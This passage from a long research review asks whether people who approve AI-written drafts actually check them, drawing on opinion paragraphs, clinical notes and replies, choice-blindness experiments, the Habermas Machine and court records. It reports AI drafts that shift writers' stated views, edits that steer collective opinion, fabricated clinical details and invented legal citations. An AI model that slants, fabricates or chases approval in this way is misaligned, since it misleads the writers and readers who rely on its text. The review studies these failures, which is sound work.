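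This result is the most useful for telling whether people approved drafts because they liked them or because they were careless. People who didn't read the drafts would have liked the reranked paragraphs as much as the ordinary ones. The writers liked the reranked paragraphs less, though these were more faithful to their views, so they evidently read closely enough to notice a difference. They seem to have cared more about how well the text made them come across than about whether it stated their position accurately. This is partly due to the question they were asked, since someone choosing a text to explain her opinion to others has good reason to value clarity.

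A more direct test would be to insert into the draft a reason that contradicts one of the writer's own bullet points, and count how often writers remove it. None of the five studies did this.

### How approved drafts affect their readers

The differences that writers let through matter more if readers respond to them. Röttger and colleagues tested whether they do with a game in which 802 people each received 20p and decided how much to give to the writer of a paragraph. They were told that the writer would get three times that amount and could send some back, so a larger gift meant more trust. The researchers had actually fixed the returns in advance. People gave AI-assisted writers 1.56p more on average.

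In the last study, 7,996 people rated their agreement with a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. The AI-assisted paragraphs shifted their ratings 1.41 points more on a 100-point scale than the human ones. This difference is small compared with the shifts of about seven points that Hackenburg's team obtained with AI messages meant to persuade, but the writers in this study were only explaining what they thought.

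Both effects were larger where the AI had changed readers' impressions more. The AI paragraphs that changed impressions least were no more persuasive than the writers' own, while those that changed them most had an advantage of 2.87 points. The researchers conclude that the effects come from distortion rather than from AI assistance in general. However, they selected the pairs of paragraphs whose ratings had differed most and least, instead of assigning the level of distortion at random, and those ratings included clarity and informativeness. Since the AI changed impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, the pairs with high distortion probably contained worse human writing. An AI paragraph would look more trustworthy and persuasive next to a poor one even if it represented the writer perfectly.

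### Authors paid to get an abstract accepted

Röttger's writers had nothing to lose by approving a bad draft, but *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave people a financial reason to improve one. The researchers asked 297 authors with a background in computer science to each edit three abstracts for an imaginary conference. Participants saw extracts from each paper to check the abstract against. They earned $15 for taking part. The researchers chose one of each participant's abstracts at random and paid another $15 if at least two of three reviewers accepted it.

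Half the participants edited published abstracts written by the papers' authors, and the other half edited abstracts GPT-4o had written from the extracts. In each group, some participants knew where the abstracts came from and others didn't. The researchers measured editing by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes.

| Abstract and what its editor knew | Average edit distance | Accepted by reviewers |
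|---|---|---|
| Human-written, source not disclosed | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human-written, source disclosed | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI-written, source not disclosed | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI-written, source disclosed | 211 | 77.3% |

When authors didn't know the source, they made about 65 fewer changes to AI abstracts than to human ones. When they did know, the gap was only 37, which could be due to chance. The gap narrowed because knowing the source reduced changes to human abstracts more than changes to AI ones. Hazra and colleagues suggest that people hesitate to rewrite something they know an expert wrote. The paper's conclusion says AI abstracts received more edits after disclosure, but its averages show that they received fewer, though that drop could also be due to chance.

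Even the narrowing could easily be due to chance, because authors varied enormously in how much they edited. The comparison of human abstracts with and without disclosure is only just statistically significant (p = .045), and the test treats an author's three abstracts as if three different people had edited them.

Authors with a bachelor's or master's degree edited AI abstracts less than human ones, while those with doctorates edited them more. Experience may help people notice problems in fluent prose, just as it partly protected the radiologists who saw wrong ratings. But authors with doctorates may instead have edited more because they had firmer views about style, since the changes that authors typically made to AI abstracts were stylistic, such as replacing abstract nouns with verbs.

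In interviews, some authors described themselves as vigilant. One compared AI to an employee whose work has to be rechecked until it proves reliable. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that, on average, people made the fewest changes to abstracts they knew were AI-written. However, the researchers interviewed only six authors, and a person can check a text carefully and decide not to change it.

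Authors rated the AI abstracts as more readable when they didn't know the source (73 out of 100, compared with 68), and they edited abstracts less when they found them readable. They may have edited less because polish lowered their scrutiny or because readable abstracts need less work. The reviewers' decisions support the second explanation, because they accepted AI and human abstracts at similar rates despite the lighter editing. But the reviewers only compared each edited abstract with the published one and judged whether it did the research justice. Finding out whether the authors had let factual errors through would require checking the abstracts against the papers.

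### Drafts with known errors

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran a simulation in which primary-care doctors replied to patients' messages. The doctors could use AI-written drafts, some of which contained planted errors. The doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors and sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

Since the doctors missed more errors than that, they must also have edited some faulty drafts without correcting the error, like the restyler in the invented table of reviewers. Anyone relying on a record of edits would have counted those drafts as reviewed. As in the Pakistani trial, no real patient depended on the result.

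Planted errors are usually false statements in the text, but they could also be omissions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes a way to create omissions. The AI showed participants a plan and then a draft based on it. The researchers put the errors into the plan, for example by leaving out a step, and kept the draft consistent with it. Participants who compared the two would therefore find nothing wrong, and to notice the missing step they had to think about what the task required. The resident has the same problem if the city's model chooses volunteers at the start and then writes four paragraphs consistent with that choice.

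#### Errors that models made themselves

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI-drafted discharge notes. The auditors found one fabrication, in a draft that said staff had applied a splint and a dressing when they hadn't. Of the six physicians who worked from this draft, five removed the claim, and the least experienced one left it in. The physicians did much better than those in Biro's simulation, but this was a single error, and a treatment that nobody gave is easy for a physician to notice.

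The auditors also found six omissions. When the same physicians wrote notes on those cases without AI, they left out the same item in 21 of 36 notes, so most of them probably didn't consider it important. Without those notes for comparison, a study might have counted the omissions as failures of the AI and of the people who reviewed its drafts.

People also scrutinize drafts by choosing which ones to use. Medical staff in some hospitals decline most drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that staff at one New York health system used 19.4% of them. The drafts staff choose seem to be better than average. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated checker on drafted replies to 1,570 messages. It found 0.27 errors per draft among the 132 that staff had used, and 0.69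 among those they had discarded.

A few subtle errors, such as failing to tell a patient to seek more urgent care, were more common in the drafts that staff used. This would fit Skitka's experiments, where people overlooked what the aid hadn't mentioned. But the difference was only 1.1 percentage points, or one or two drafts out of 132. Staff may also have used drafts mainly for simple messages, in which the AI had fewer chances to make mistakes.

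Deadlines probably make the problem worse. In *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), journalists used an AI tool to turn news stories into short videos, and an editor then traced the sources of the mistakes. The tool had introduced 11 of the 15 major errors and 15 of the 19 minor ones, and the journalists had accepted and filmed all of these. The figures exclude AI errors that the journalists caught, so the share they missed is unknown. The editor also objected to the AI's positive tone, which resembles the extra optimism that readers perceived in Röttger's paragraphs.

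Careful review may also use up much of the time that a draft saves. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a pilot trial at Kyoto University Hospital, 17 physicians wrote documents for simulated patients. Those who edited AI drafts finished discharge summaries about a minute sooner on average than those who started from scratch, but the confidence interval ran from two and a half minutes faster to half a minute slower. For referral letters, editing a draft took longer than starting from scratch. A reviewer who has to finish much faster than she could write the document herself may have to skim.

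### Light edits that change the meaning

Asking a model to correct only the grammar looks like a safer way to use it, since the person has already decided what to say. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, using 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised their essays after an expert commented on them. The researchers gave the first drafts and the comments to three models, with instructions ranging from correcting the grammar to expanding the argument, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

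One student had concluded that the advantages of self-driving cars didn't outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America wasn't ready for them. After a grammar edit that dropped "perhaps" and reversed the comparison, the text said that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits, and that America wasn't ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The new sentence hardly makes sense, but it is fluent and still says America isn't ready, so a student looking for spelling mistakes could easily miss the change.

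To measure such changes across all the essays, Abdulhai and colleagues converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar texts lie close together. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in many directions, while the models moved them further and mostly in the same direction, even when asked for minimal or grammatical changes. Vocabulary and style also affect this measure, so a large movement doesn't always mean the argument changed. The expert's comments may also have encouraged the models to alter the content, although the essays' emotional tone shifted even more when the models didn't see the comments.

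*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) is more reassuring about content. Across more than 880,000 texts, it found that models kept the core content when they polished or rewrote something, but made people's styles more alike. The two findings are compatible, because an essay can keep its topic and nearly all its points and still lose the "perhaps" that made its conclusion tentative. A high average score for preserved content doesn't rule out a change to a sentence that is important to the writer.

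The edited essays in both studies show what a reviewer would have to catch, but no one approved them, so the studies don't measure how often a reviewer would catch it. Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 100 participants wrote about whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with access to a chatbot. Compared with people without AI, those who let the chatbot write much of the text felt that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice. They were about as satisfied with the result, though, so satisfaction with a draft doesn't establish that it sounds like its author.

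The essays of these heavy users were also 69% more likely to stay neutral on the question. This seems to contradict Röttger's finding that AI makes people sound more extreme. One likely reason is that Röttger's models always had the writer's position, while someone who asks a chatbot for an essay may never state one. Participants also chose how much to use the chatbot, which weakens the comparison, because people with no strong view about money and happiness may have been more likely to let it write for them.

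#### Many small changes in the same direction

In July 2026, Crossmap News' *AI Editing Tools Could Shift Public Opinion by Quietly Rewriting Users' Words* described research from Oxford and Potsdam that the Guardian had reported. The description fits *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), by Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues. That paper is separate from Röttger's, which also came from Oxford and Potsdam, and it did not have people approve or reject drafts.

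Tsirtsis and colleagues asked nine models to improve real social media posts on contested topics while preserving their voice and meaning. LinkedIn offered a similar feature for more than two years. The researchers scored how strongly each post supported or opposed its topic, and looked only at edited posts that stayed on the same side as the original, assuming that users would reject the others. All nine models still shifted posts in a consistent direction on most topics, for example in favour of feminism and against atheism.

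A model's answers to opinion questions only moderately predicted these shifts. When asked about atheism, the models gave favourable answers, but their edits made people's posts about it less favourable. A company that tests its writing assistant by asking it political questions could therefore miss how the assistant's edits change the views expressed in a post.

The researchers also worked out what might happen if everyone on a network used such a tool. In their model, a person's opinion x lies between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour), and others see an edited version of it:

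f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

Here ν is the opinion the AI pulls every post towards, and m is the weight the writer's own opinion keeps. In each round, people form a new opinion by averaging the one they started with and the edited opinions of the people they follow. The AI has the same effect as adding one person whom everyone follows and whose opinion never changes.

In an invented example, everyone starts at 0.5, the AI pulls posts towards 0.8, and m is 0.9. Editing moves the first posts by only 0.03, which few writers would notice or mind. If people give 20% of the weight to their starting opinion and 80% to what they read, opinions eventually settle at about 0.59, a shift nearly three times as large as the first edit. The shift grows because people influenced by the edited posts write new posts, which the AI edits again.

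This calculation assumes that people take each post as a faithful statement of its writer's opinion. Readers who knew that AI had edited the posts might discount them, which would make the shift smaller. But they could not tell which posts to discount, or by how much, without seeing what the writers had typed.

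## Experiments on endorsing statements written on one's behalf

Röttger's writers may have approved paragraphs that exaggerated their views because they didn't notice the exaggeration, or because they noticed and didn't mind. Years earlier, psychologists in Sweden had tested whether people notice much larger changes. They asked people for their opinions, secretly altered the answers, and then asked them to explain those answers. Many people defended opinions they had never expressed, an effect the researchers call choice blindness.

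### Secretly altered answers

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Some of the statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the clipboard's back and exposed versions of those statements with the opposite meaning. The ratings already on the page stayed the same, so someone who had strongly agreed with a ban on mass surveillance of email now seemed to agree just as strongly with allowing it.

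Participants then read three of their answers aloud, two of which the trick had reversed, and gave their reasons. The researchers counted a reversal as noticed if the person corrected it or said when questioned afterwards that something had seemed wrong. Even by this generous standard, people noticed only 44% of the reversals of general principles and 50% of those about current issues. Overall, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of at least one of their original answers.

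*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar trick on voters during Sweden's 2010 election campaign. As each person filled in a survey on 12 issues that divided the left and right coalitions, the experimenter secretly filled in a copy that favoured the other side, then stuck it over the original. The 113 people who received false answers corrected 22% of the false answers they had to explain. The experimenter then added up the answers with them, and 92% accepted a total that put them in the wrong coalition.

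Their voting intentions moved an average of 16 points towards the false result on a 100-point scale, compared with about 2 points for people who saw their real answers. One in ten switched coalitions, and another 19% became undecided. The paper's headline figure of 48% willing to consider switching includes 12% who were undecided both before and after. The experimenter explained the trick straight afterwards, so the study can't show whether the changes would have lasted.

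*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants, in which a tablet moved two of each person's answers to the opposite side of the scale. People corrected about half of these. When they answered the same questions on paper a few minutes later, their opinions on the altered questions had shifted towards the false answers by 12 to 13 points out of 100, relative to their opinions on the unaltered questions. After a week the difference was about 5 points in one experiment and 7 in the other. These averages include the false answers that people had corrected, so the shift was larger for the ones they accepted.

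Half the participants had to give reasons for the answers they saw, and the paper concludes that arguing for a false answer made people shift more. Among the false answers people accepted, the shift after a few minutes was about 10 points larger when they had given reasons. But people who had to give reasons corrected more of the false answers, so the answers they did accept may have come from people who were easier to persuade. Across all the false answers, including the corrected ones, having to give reasons made no reliable difference to the shift in either experiment.

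Other researchers have repeated the procedure in different settings. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) adapted the Swedish election study for Argentina's 2015 presidential election, in person and online. *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Strandberg, Hall and colleagues, 2019) looked for traits that predict who will correct a false answer. *Depolarizing American voters* (Strandberg, Olson and colleagues, 2020) used milder changes to people's answers. Before the 2016 election, people in New York compared Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on traits such as courage, and the experimenter moved most of their answers towards the middle.

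| Experiment | People who saw altered answers | Change to the answers | Altered answers noticed or corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall and colleagues, 2012 | 160 | Reversed | 44% to 50% |
| Hall and colleagues, 2013 | 113 | Moved to the other side | 22% |
| Rieznik and colleagues, in person | 56 | Moved to the other side | 40% |
| Rieznik and colleagues, online | 2,472 | Moved just past the midpoint | 45% |
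| Strandberg and colleagues, 2018 | 140 and 232 | Moved to the other side | 48% and 50% |
| Strandberg and colleagues, 2019 | 118 | Moved to the other side | 58% |
| Strandberg and colleagues, 2020 | 69 | Moved towards the middle | 12% |

People corrected the fewest answers in the New York experiment, where the change made their opinions more moderate but usually didn't reverse them. An AI draft that gets someone's position roughly right is closer to such a change than to a reversal.

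Accepting altered answers didn't always affect people's broader political loyalties. None of the Argentinians interviewed in person switched candidates. Online, 5% of people with altered answers changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of people with unaltered ones, a difference that could be due to chance. In New York, people who had accepted more moderate answers rated the two candidates' competence as far apart as the comparison group did.

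### Whether people held the views at all

These people may have had no real opinions to defend, and the evidence partly supports this objection. People were more likely to correct an answer if their original answer had been near either end of the scale, and Rieznik's team considers it almost impossible to trick someone who agrees very strongly with a statement.

An experiment with AI-written text also fits the objection. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose the better of two AI responses and then explained their choice, but sometimes they saw the response they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen. They noticed only 9% of 200 swaps. However, their choices matched the existing labels for the same pairs just 56% of the time, little better than chance, so many of them may have had hardly any preference between the responses.

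Weak opinions can't fully explain these results, though. In the 2012 experiment, people missed 31% of the reversals even when their original answer was at the very end of the scale. In the 2013 experiment, people who called themselves politically engaged or certain of their views corrected no more false answers than anyone else. In the 2019 experiment, researchers asked people how important each issue was to them and how committed they were to their view. Neither measure clearly predicted corrections once the researchers accounted for how extreme the answer was, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest effect.

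Opinions were fairly stable when nobody interfered with them. In the first of the 2018 experiments, 12% of unaltered answers had crossed the midpoint a week later, compared with 41% of the altered answers that people had accepted. Many of these opinions seem to have been real but easy to change. For a city that collects residents' views, this is worse than if residents had no opinions, because a false draft could replace a view that would otherwise have lasted.

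### Noticing without objecting

Some people may notice a false answer and say nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) argues that this is common, based on experiments in which people chose between two pictures and sometimes had to explain the one they had rejected as if they had chosen it. In the paper, 41 people objected to 56% of the swaps between photographs. Once they knew about the swaps, they identified 84% of them. They may have worked some of these out only in hindsight, but their pupils had also widened during swaps they didn't mention, a sign of surprise. Ten people never objected, and nine of those said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

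Political answers show a weaker version of this. Rieznik's online participants were less confident in the false answers they kept than in real answers of similar strength (74 out of 100, compared with 80). But silent noticing doesn't easily explain the 2018 results, because someone who noticed a false answer and kept quiet out of politeness would have little reason to move towards it on a paper survey a week later.

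The distinction between overlooking a mistake and knowingly approving it matters more for choosing a remedy than for interpreting an approval. If the resident from the budget example clicks "approve" on a draft she knows misstates her view, the city is misled just as badly as if she had missed the mistake. An easier way to object might help her, whereas someone who overlooked the mistake would need help finding it.

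The rates in the table may overstate how often people would accept a false AI draft. Participants thought they were looking at their own survey marks, which they had no reason to expect would change. When they did object, they usually assumed that they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. The resident knows that a machine wrote her proposal, so she can attribute an error to the machine instead of herself. On the other hand, a four-paragraph proposal is harder to check than a single mark, so she may be more likely to miss an error.

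### Group statements from the Habermas Machine

A statement of a group's view is harder to check, because each member knows only her own view. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) had an AI system write such statements in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. They named the system the Habermas Machine after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

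Groups usually had five members, who wrote privately instead of talking to each other. Each member had five minutes to write a paragraph giving their opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model used these paragraphs to write many candidate statements for the group. Another predicted how each member would rank the candidates, and the system combined the predictions in a simulated election to choose which statements to show.

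The members then ranked the statements themselves, and each wrote a critique of the winner. The system used the critiques to write revised statements, which the members also ranked. Finally, they chose between the original winner and the revised winner. The whole process took about 15 minutes per question.

To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. The mediators received training and were promised a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. The mediators weren't professionals, and they had no critique round in this experiment. The AI's statements were also longer (126 words compared with 105), but members endorsed them more strongly even when the researchers adjusted for length.

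People who had not been in the groups rated the AI's statements as clearer and more informative, but there was no reliable difference in how fairly the statements summarized the members' opinions or in whether they included the minority's view. So members may have preferred the AI's statements partly because they were better written.

Members' views also moved closer together. Agreement, measured as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, grew by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement didn't increase among 372 people who read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator. The AI may not have been essential, however, because views converged similarly when a human mediator's statement had won.

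After two-thirds of the discussions, members said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original paragraph. Many of them may have changed their minds, since they had just read a statement that took account of other people's reasons. But they were also comparing polished prose with a paragraph they had written in five minutes.

The researchers then held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit didn't change. Tessler and colleagues argue that bias in the AI didn't cause these shifts, because groups that received more slanted statements didn't reliably shift further in the direction of the slant. This test compares groups, so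 it could miss a slant shared by all the groups' statements. The surveys came immediately before and after the discussions, so they didn't measure how long the shifts lasted.

### How closely the members checked

The members evidently paid some attention to what the statements said, since they chose the revised statement over the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have favoured the revised version just because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people, in which some of the later statements came from a version of the system that hadn't seen the critiques. Members ranked statements that used their critiques above those that didn't, even after the researchers adjusted for length.

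A statement that ignores a member's critique is the closest thing in these experiments to an unfaithful draft. But members could compare it with a better one, whereas the resident sees only one proposal. Ranking a statement lower also isn't the same as refusing to sign it. No statement deliberately misrepresented the group, so the experiments don't show how many members would have endorsed one that did. The assembly also doesn't show how often members would amend a statement unprompted, because writing a critique was part of the procedure. People probably read a text more carefully when they're told to criticize it than when they only have to approve it.

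How the system chooses statements makes endorsement harder to interpret. It selects text that its model predicts members will like. Such text usually reflects their opinions, but it could instead be vague or flattering. Wen's experiments showed that training a model for human approval could make its errors harder to catch, but Tessler's team didn't test whether that happened with this system.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's 2025 objection that designing a system to maximize consensus may conflict with real deliberation, and that Habermas himself didn't make consensus the purpose of deliberation. It also cites Palomo Hernández's argument that choosing the training data, what to maximize and how to combine opinions builds in a particular idea of what deliberation is for. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the system doesn't inform participants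 and relies on them to be informed already. A group could therefore check carefully that a statement reflects its members' views and still endorse a factual mistake they shared.

Tessler and colleagues respond to the worry about consensus by arguing that a group statement can describe disagreement as well as agreement. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) develops this idea, suggesting that a statement of where a group agrees and differs could be a starting point for further discussion or a vote. Such a statement might also be easier to check, since a member in the minority could look for her own position in it.

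*Habermolt* (2026) starts from a different problem, which is that people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It explores using AI representatives to deliberate on people's behalf. That would save a lot of time, but Tessler's members had their chances to object through that reading and writing. If people saw only the final statement, their approval would be the only check on whether it represented their views.

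### An altered-draft test for rubber-stamping

An organization could test how reliably people's approval of a draft shows that it matches their views by deliberately giving some of them inaccurate drafts. Suppose the city first asks residents what they want on several points, such as whether paid staff or volunteers should run the computer room. A few weeks later, it gives each resident one of three drafts, chosen at random. A faithful draft follows the resident's answers. A subtly unfaithful draft changes one of them, such as by replacing paid staff with volunteers. An opposed draft argues against having a computer room at all, although the resident had asked for one. The same model writes all three, with similar length and polish.

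The table gives invented results for 600 residents who had all asked for a computer room with paid staff. An edit counts as an objection only if it changes the point being tested, so that residents who change only the style aren't mistaken for careful readers.

| Draft | Residents who received it | Residents who approved it | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 200 | 184 | 92% |
| Subtly unfaithful | 200 | 170 | 85% |
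| Opposed | 200 | 60 | 30% |

Because the city assigned the drafts at random, the three groups should be similar. If anyone who would approve a worse draft would also approve a better one, then 30 of every 100 residents would rubber-stamp any of the drafts. Another 55 would reject the opposed draft but miss or tolerate the change from paid staff to volunteers. Only seven would approve the faithful draft and reject the other two, and the remaining eight would reject all three.

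The city needs to test both kinds of wrong draft. If it tested only the opposed one, the drop from 92% to 30% would suggest that review was working fairly well, but if it tested only the subtle one, it might conclude that hardly anyone was reading. It would also need many residents, because with 200 per group, the 95% confidence interval for the seven-point difference runs from about 1 to 13 points.

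The faithful draft is needed for comparison because people sometimes object to accurate statements too. Rieznik's online participants changed 45% of the false answers, but they also changed about 7% of the answers that nobody had altered, so not all of the changes to false answers can count as detections. The New York experiment included a rough version of this comparison. When the experimenter added up their answers, 94% of people with altered answers and 90% of people with unaltered answers gave reasons for their overall score. But the false score usually described people as "open-minded", which is easy to accept, and giving a reason for a score isn't the same as approving a proposal.

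A resident might also approve the subtly unfaithful draft because it persuaded her, or because she doesn't care much who runs the room. To separate these cases from carelessness, the city could wait until she approves the draft, then ask her who would run the room under it and whom she would prefer. If she answers "paid staff" to the first question, she missed the change. If she answers "volunteers" to both, she may have changed her mind. If she answers "volunteers" to the first and "paid staff" to the second, she noticed the change and let it go.

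If many people will sign a statement, the altered version could leave out a condition that only a minority had asked for. The city should then report approval separately for that minority, since the others can't tell from their own opinions that anything is missing. The city could also tell some people that they are the only reviewer and others that they are one of thirty, to see whether people check less when they can leave it to someone else.

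The test itself may change residents' opinions, since the 2018 experiments suggest that reading a false version of one's opinion can shift it for at least a week. The city should therefore use practice proposals that won't count, and show residents their original answers as soon as the test is over.

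## Records and surveys of AI drafts used at work

Most evidence from workplaces comes from records that organizations keep for other reasons, such as software logs and court rulings, because planting errors in real work can be dangerous. The city could test its residents with altered drafts, but a hospital could hardly put a wrong dose in a reply to a real patient. The records cover many people who have a professional duty to get the text right and whose mistakes can injure a patient or lose a case. But employers seldom assign drafts at random, and the records rarely show which drafts contained errors.

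### Drafted replies to patients

In 2023, some American hospitals began to show clinicians an AI-written reply next to a patient's message. The clinician could click "start with draft" or "start blank reply". *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks. On average, a clinician used the draft for 20% of the replies that had one. That average counts every clinician equally, regardless of how many replies they sent. Clinicians had an average of 59.4 drafts each and used 8.6, so as a group they used about 14% of the drafts.

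Later figures from New York are similar. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* reports that staff there used 12% of drafts at first and 20% after the health system refined its instructions to the model. The model also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered, which gave staff more text to read.

Use seems much higher at a Dutch university hospital. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) analysed 919 replies there and found that clinicians started from the draft in 58% of them. But in more than half of those cases, less than 10% of the wording matched the draft by one measure, so only 25% of all replies clearly kept some of it. Another measure showed much more overlap, so the drafts probably influenced between 25% and 58% of replies, and counting only clicks on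 "start with draft" would have given the higher figure.

Clinicians ignored most of the drafts, although using one took a single click. This is strong evidence that people don't accept whatever draft they are offered. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also reports that use was low in hospital pilots and that clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts they used.

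But a doctor may decline a draft without reading it because she already knows what she wants to say. The drafts may also have been poor, since early deployments used models that are now old. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that AI replies, including some by Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, frequently failed to match what clinicians would have written. If drafts improve, doctors could use more of them without checking them any more or less carefully.

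Time logs give a rough idea of how much attention the drafts got. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the few randomized workplace studies. Fifty-two physicians in San Diego volunteered, and the researchers randomly chose who would get drafts immediately and who would wait three weeks. They also compared these physicians with another 70 who got no drafts. Drafts increased the time physicians spent reading before they began a reply by 21.8% (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 41.0%). Their replies became 17.9% longer, and the time they spent writing didn't reliably change.

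The typical reading time in the first group rose only from 26 seconds to 31, and five extra seconds isn't enough to read a hundred-word draft. Physicians probably just glanced at many drafts. Those who started from a draft may have read it properly after they clicked, but the log recorded that as writing time. At Stanford, neither reading time nor writing time reliably changed, yet clinicians who answered surveys before and after the pilot reported that their work had become less taxing. Fewer than half of the 162 clinicians answered both surveys, and there was no comparison group, so the improvement may have had other causes.

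Tai-Seale and colleagues also print a few drafts beside the replies physicians sent. One draft told a patient with elbow pain that an X-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The physician kept only the sentence about the patient's knee and wrote that X-rays were unlikely to show much unless there had been an injury. Another draft offered to prescribe a dose the pharmacy had in stock. The physician kept the draft's holiday greetings but replaced the offer with a question about side effects. These physicians clearly read the drafts critically. But a few examples can't show how often physicians did this, and in Biro's simulation doctors missed about two-thirds of the planted errors.

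### Notes drafted from a recorded visit

Many clinicians now use an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the patient's record. A clinician who has turned on a scribe usually starts from its draft, so she has accepted the tool before she judges the text.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. The vendor supplied editing data for 960 of them. Physicians typically changed 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. They also rated 356 drafts for errors. About two-thirds had none, while 5.3% had an error that could have caused serious harm if it had stayed in the note. One draft listed diabetes for a patient who didn't have it, and another included an instruction to start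 taking aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician had never proposed.

Far more notes were free of errors than were left unedited, so there is no sign that these physicians approved notes blindly. But if 5.3% of all the drafts had a serious error, about 400 did, and nobody knows how many of those errors remained in the final notes. The ratings may also be too favourable, because physicians were rating notes of their own visits. A physician who overlooks an error while rating a draft would probably overlook it while editing too.

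Averages can also hide a few people who barely edit. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with final notes at the University of California, Irvine by counting changes in medical and everyday health terms. Of the 207 clinicians with enough notes to classify, 175 edited moderately and 28 heavily. The other four left the terms unchanged in every section they signed. They may have been approving drafts without checking them, or changing things the study didn't count, such as numbers. A hospital could find out by reading some of their notes.

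Clinicians in Irvine made mostly substantive edits to AI-drafted notes. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, classified 713 edits in 200 notes. Forty per cent involved tests or procedures, 30% symptoms and 27% medication, and an edit could belong to several categories. Only about 7% involved tone or how certain the note sounded. In one example, a clinician replaced "one pump" of an epilepsy drug with 500 milligrams. The people who edited AI-written abstracts for Hazra's team mostly changed the style, perhaps because they hadn't done the research described, whereas the clinicians had been in the room with the patient. However, Guo and colleagues sampled only notes that someone had edited, so their results don't cover the notes that clinicians left alone.

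Being in the room also helps clinicians notice what an AI draft leaves out, which people in experiments often miss. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, examined 30,000 visits recorded by an AI scribe from Abridge, a company where all of the researchers worked or had been interns. They estimate that in more than 45% of edited notes, the clinician made at least one change that the model's inputs didn't support. Some of these changes reflected the clinician's judgement or preference, but others added facts that weren't available to the AI, such as something a colleague had mentioned.

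In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors added a median of 50 words to each note and deleted none. The drafts may have contained few false statements, or the doctors may have been better at noticing gaps than falsehoods. Skitka's students often missed events that the aid didn't announce, but a doctor who has just seen a patient remembers what the note should include.

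AI scribes don't always reduce editing time either. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* compared AI-assisted and ordinary notes by the same 164 emergency clinicians and found no reliable difference in active editing time. Across all the notes, the AI-assisted ones required 722 fewer typed characters. Clinicians may have used the time they saved on typing to check the notes, or they may have used the scribe for more complicated visits.

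### Invented citations in court

Court records of AI use consist almost entirely of failures, unlike hospital logs, which include drafts that went well. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material a model made up, usually a citation to a case that doesn't exist. It listed about 712 cases at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had tripled to 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill AI, a software vendor.

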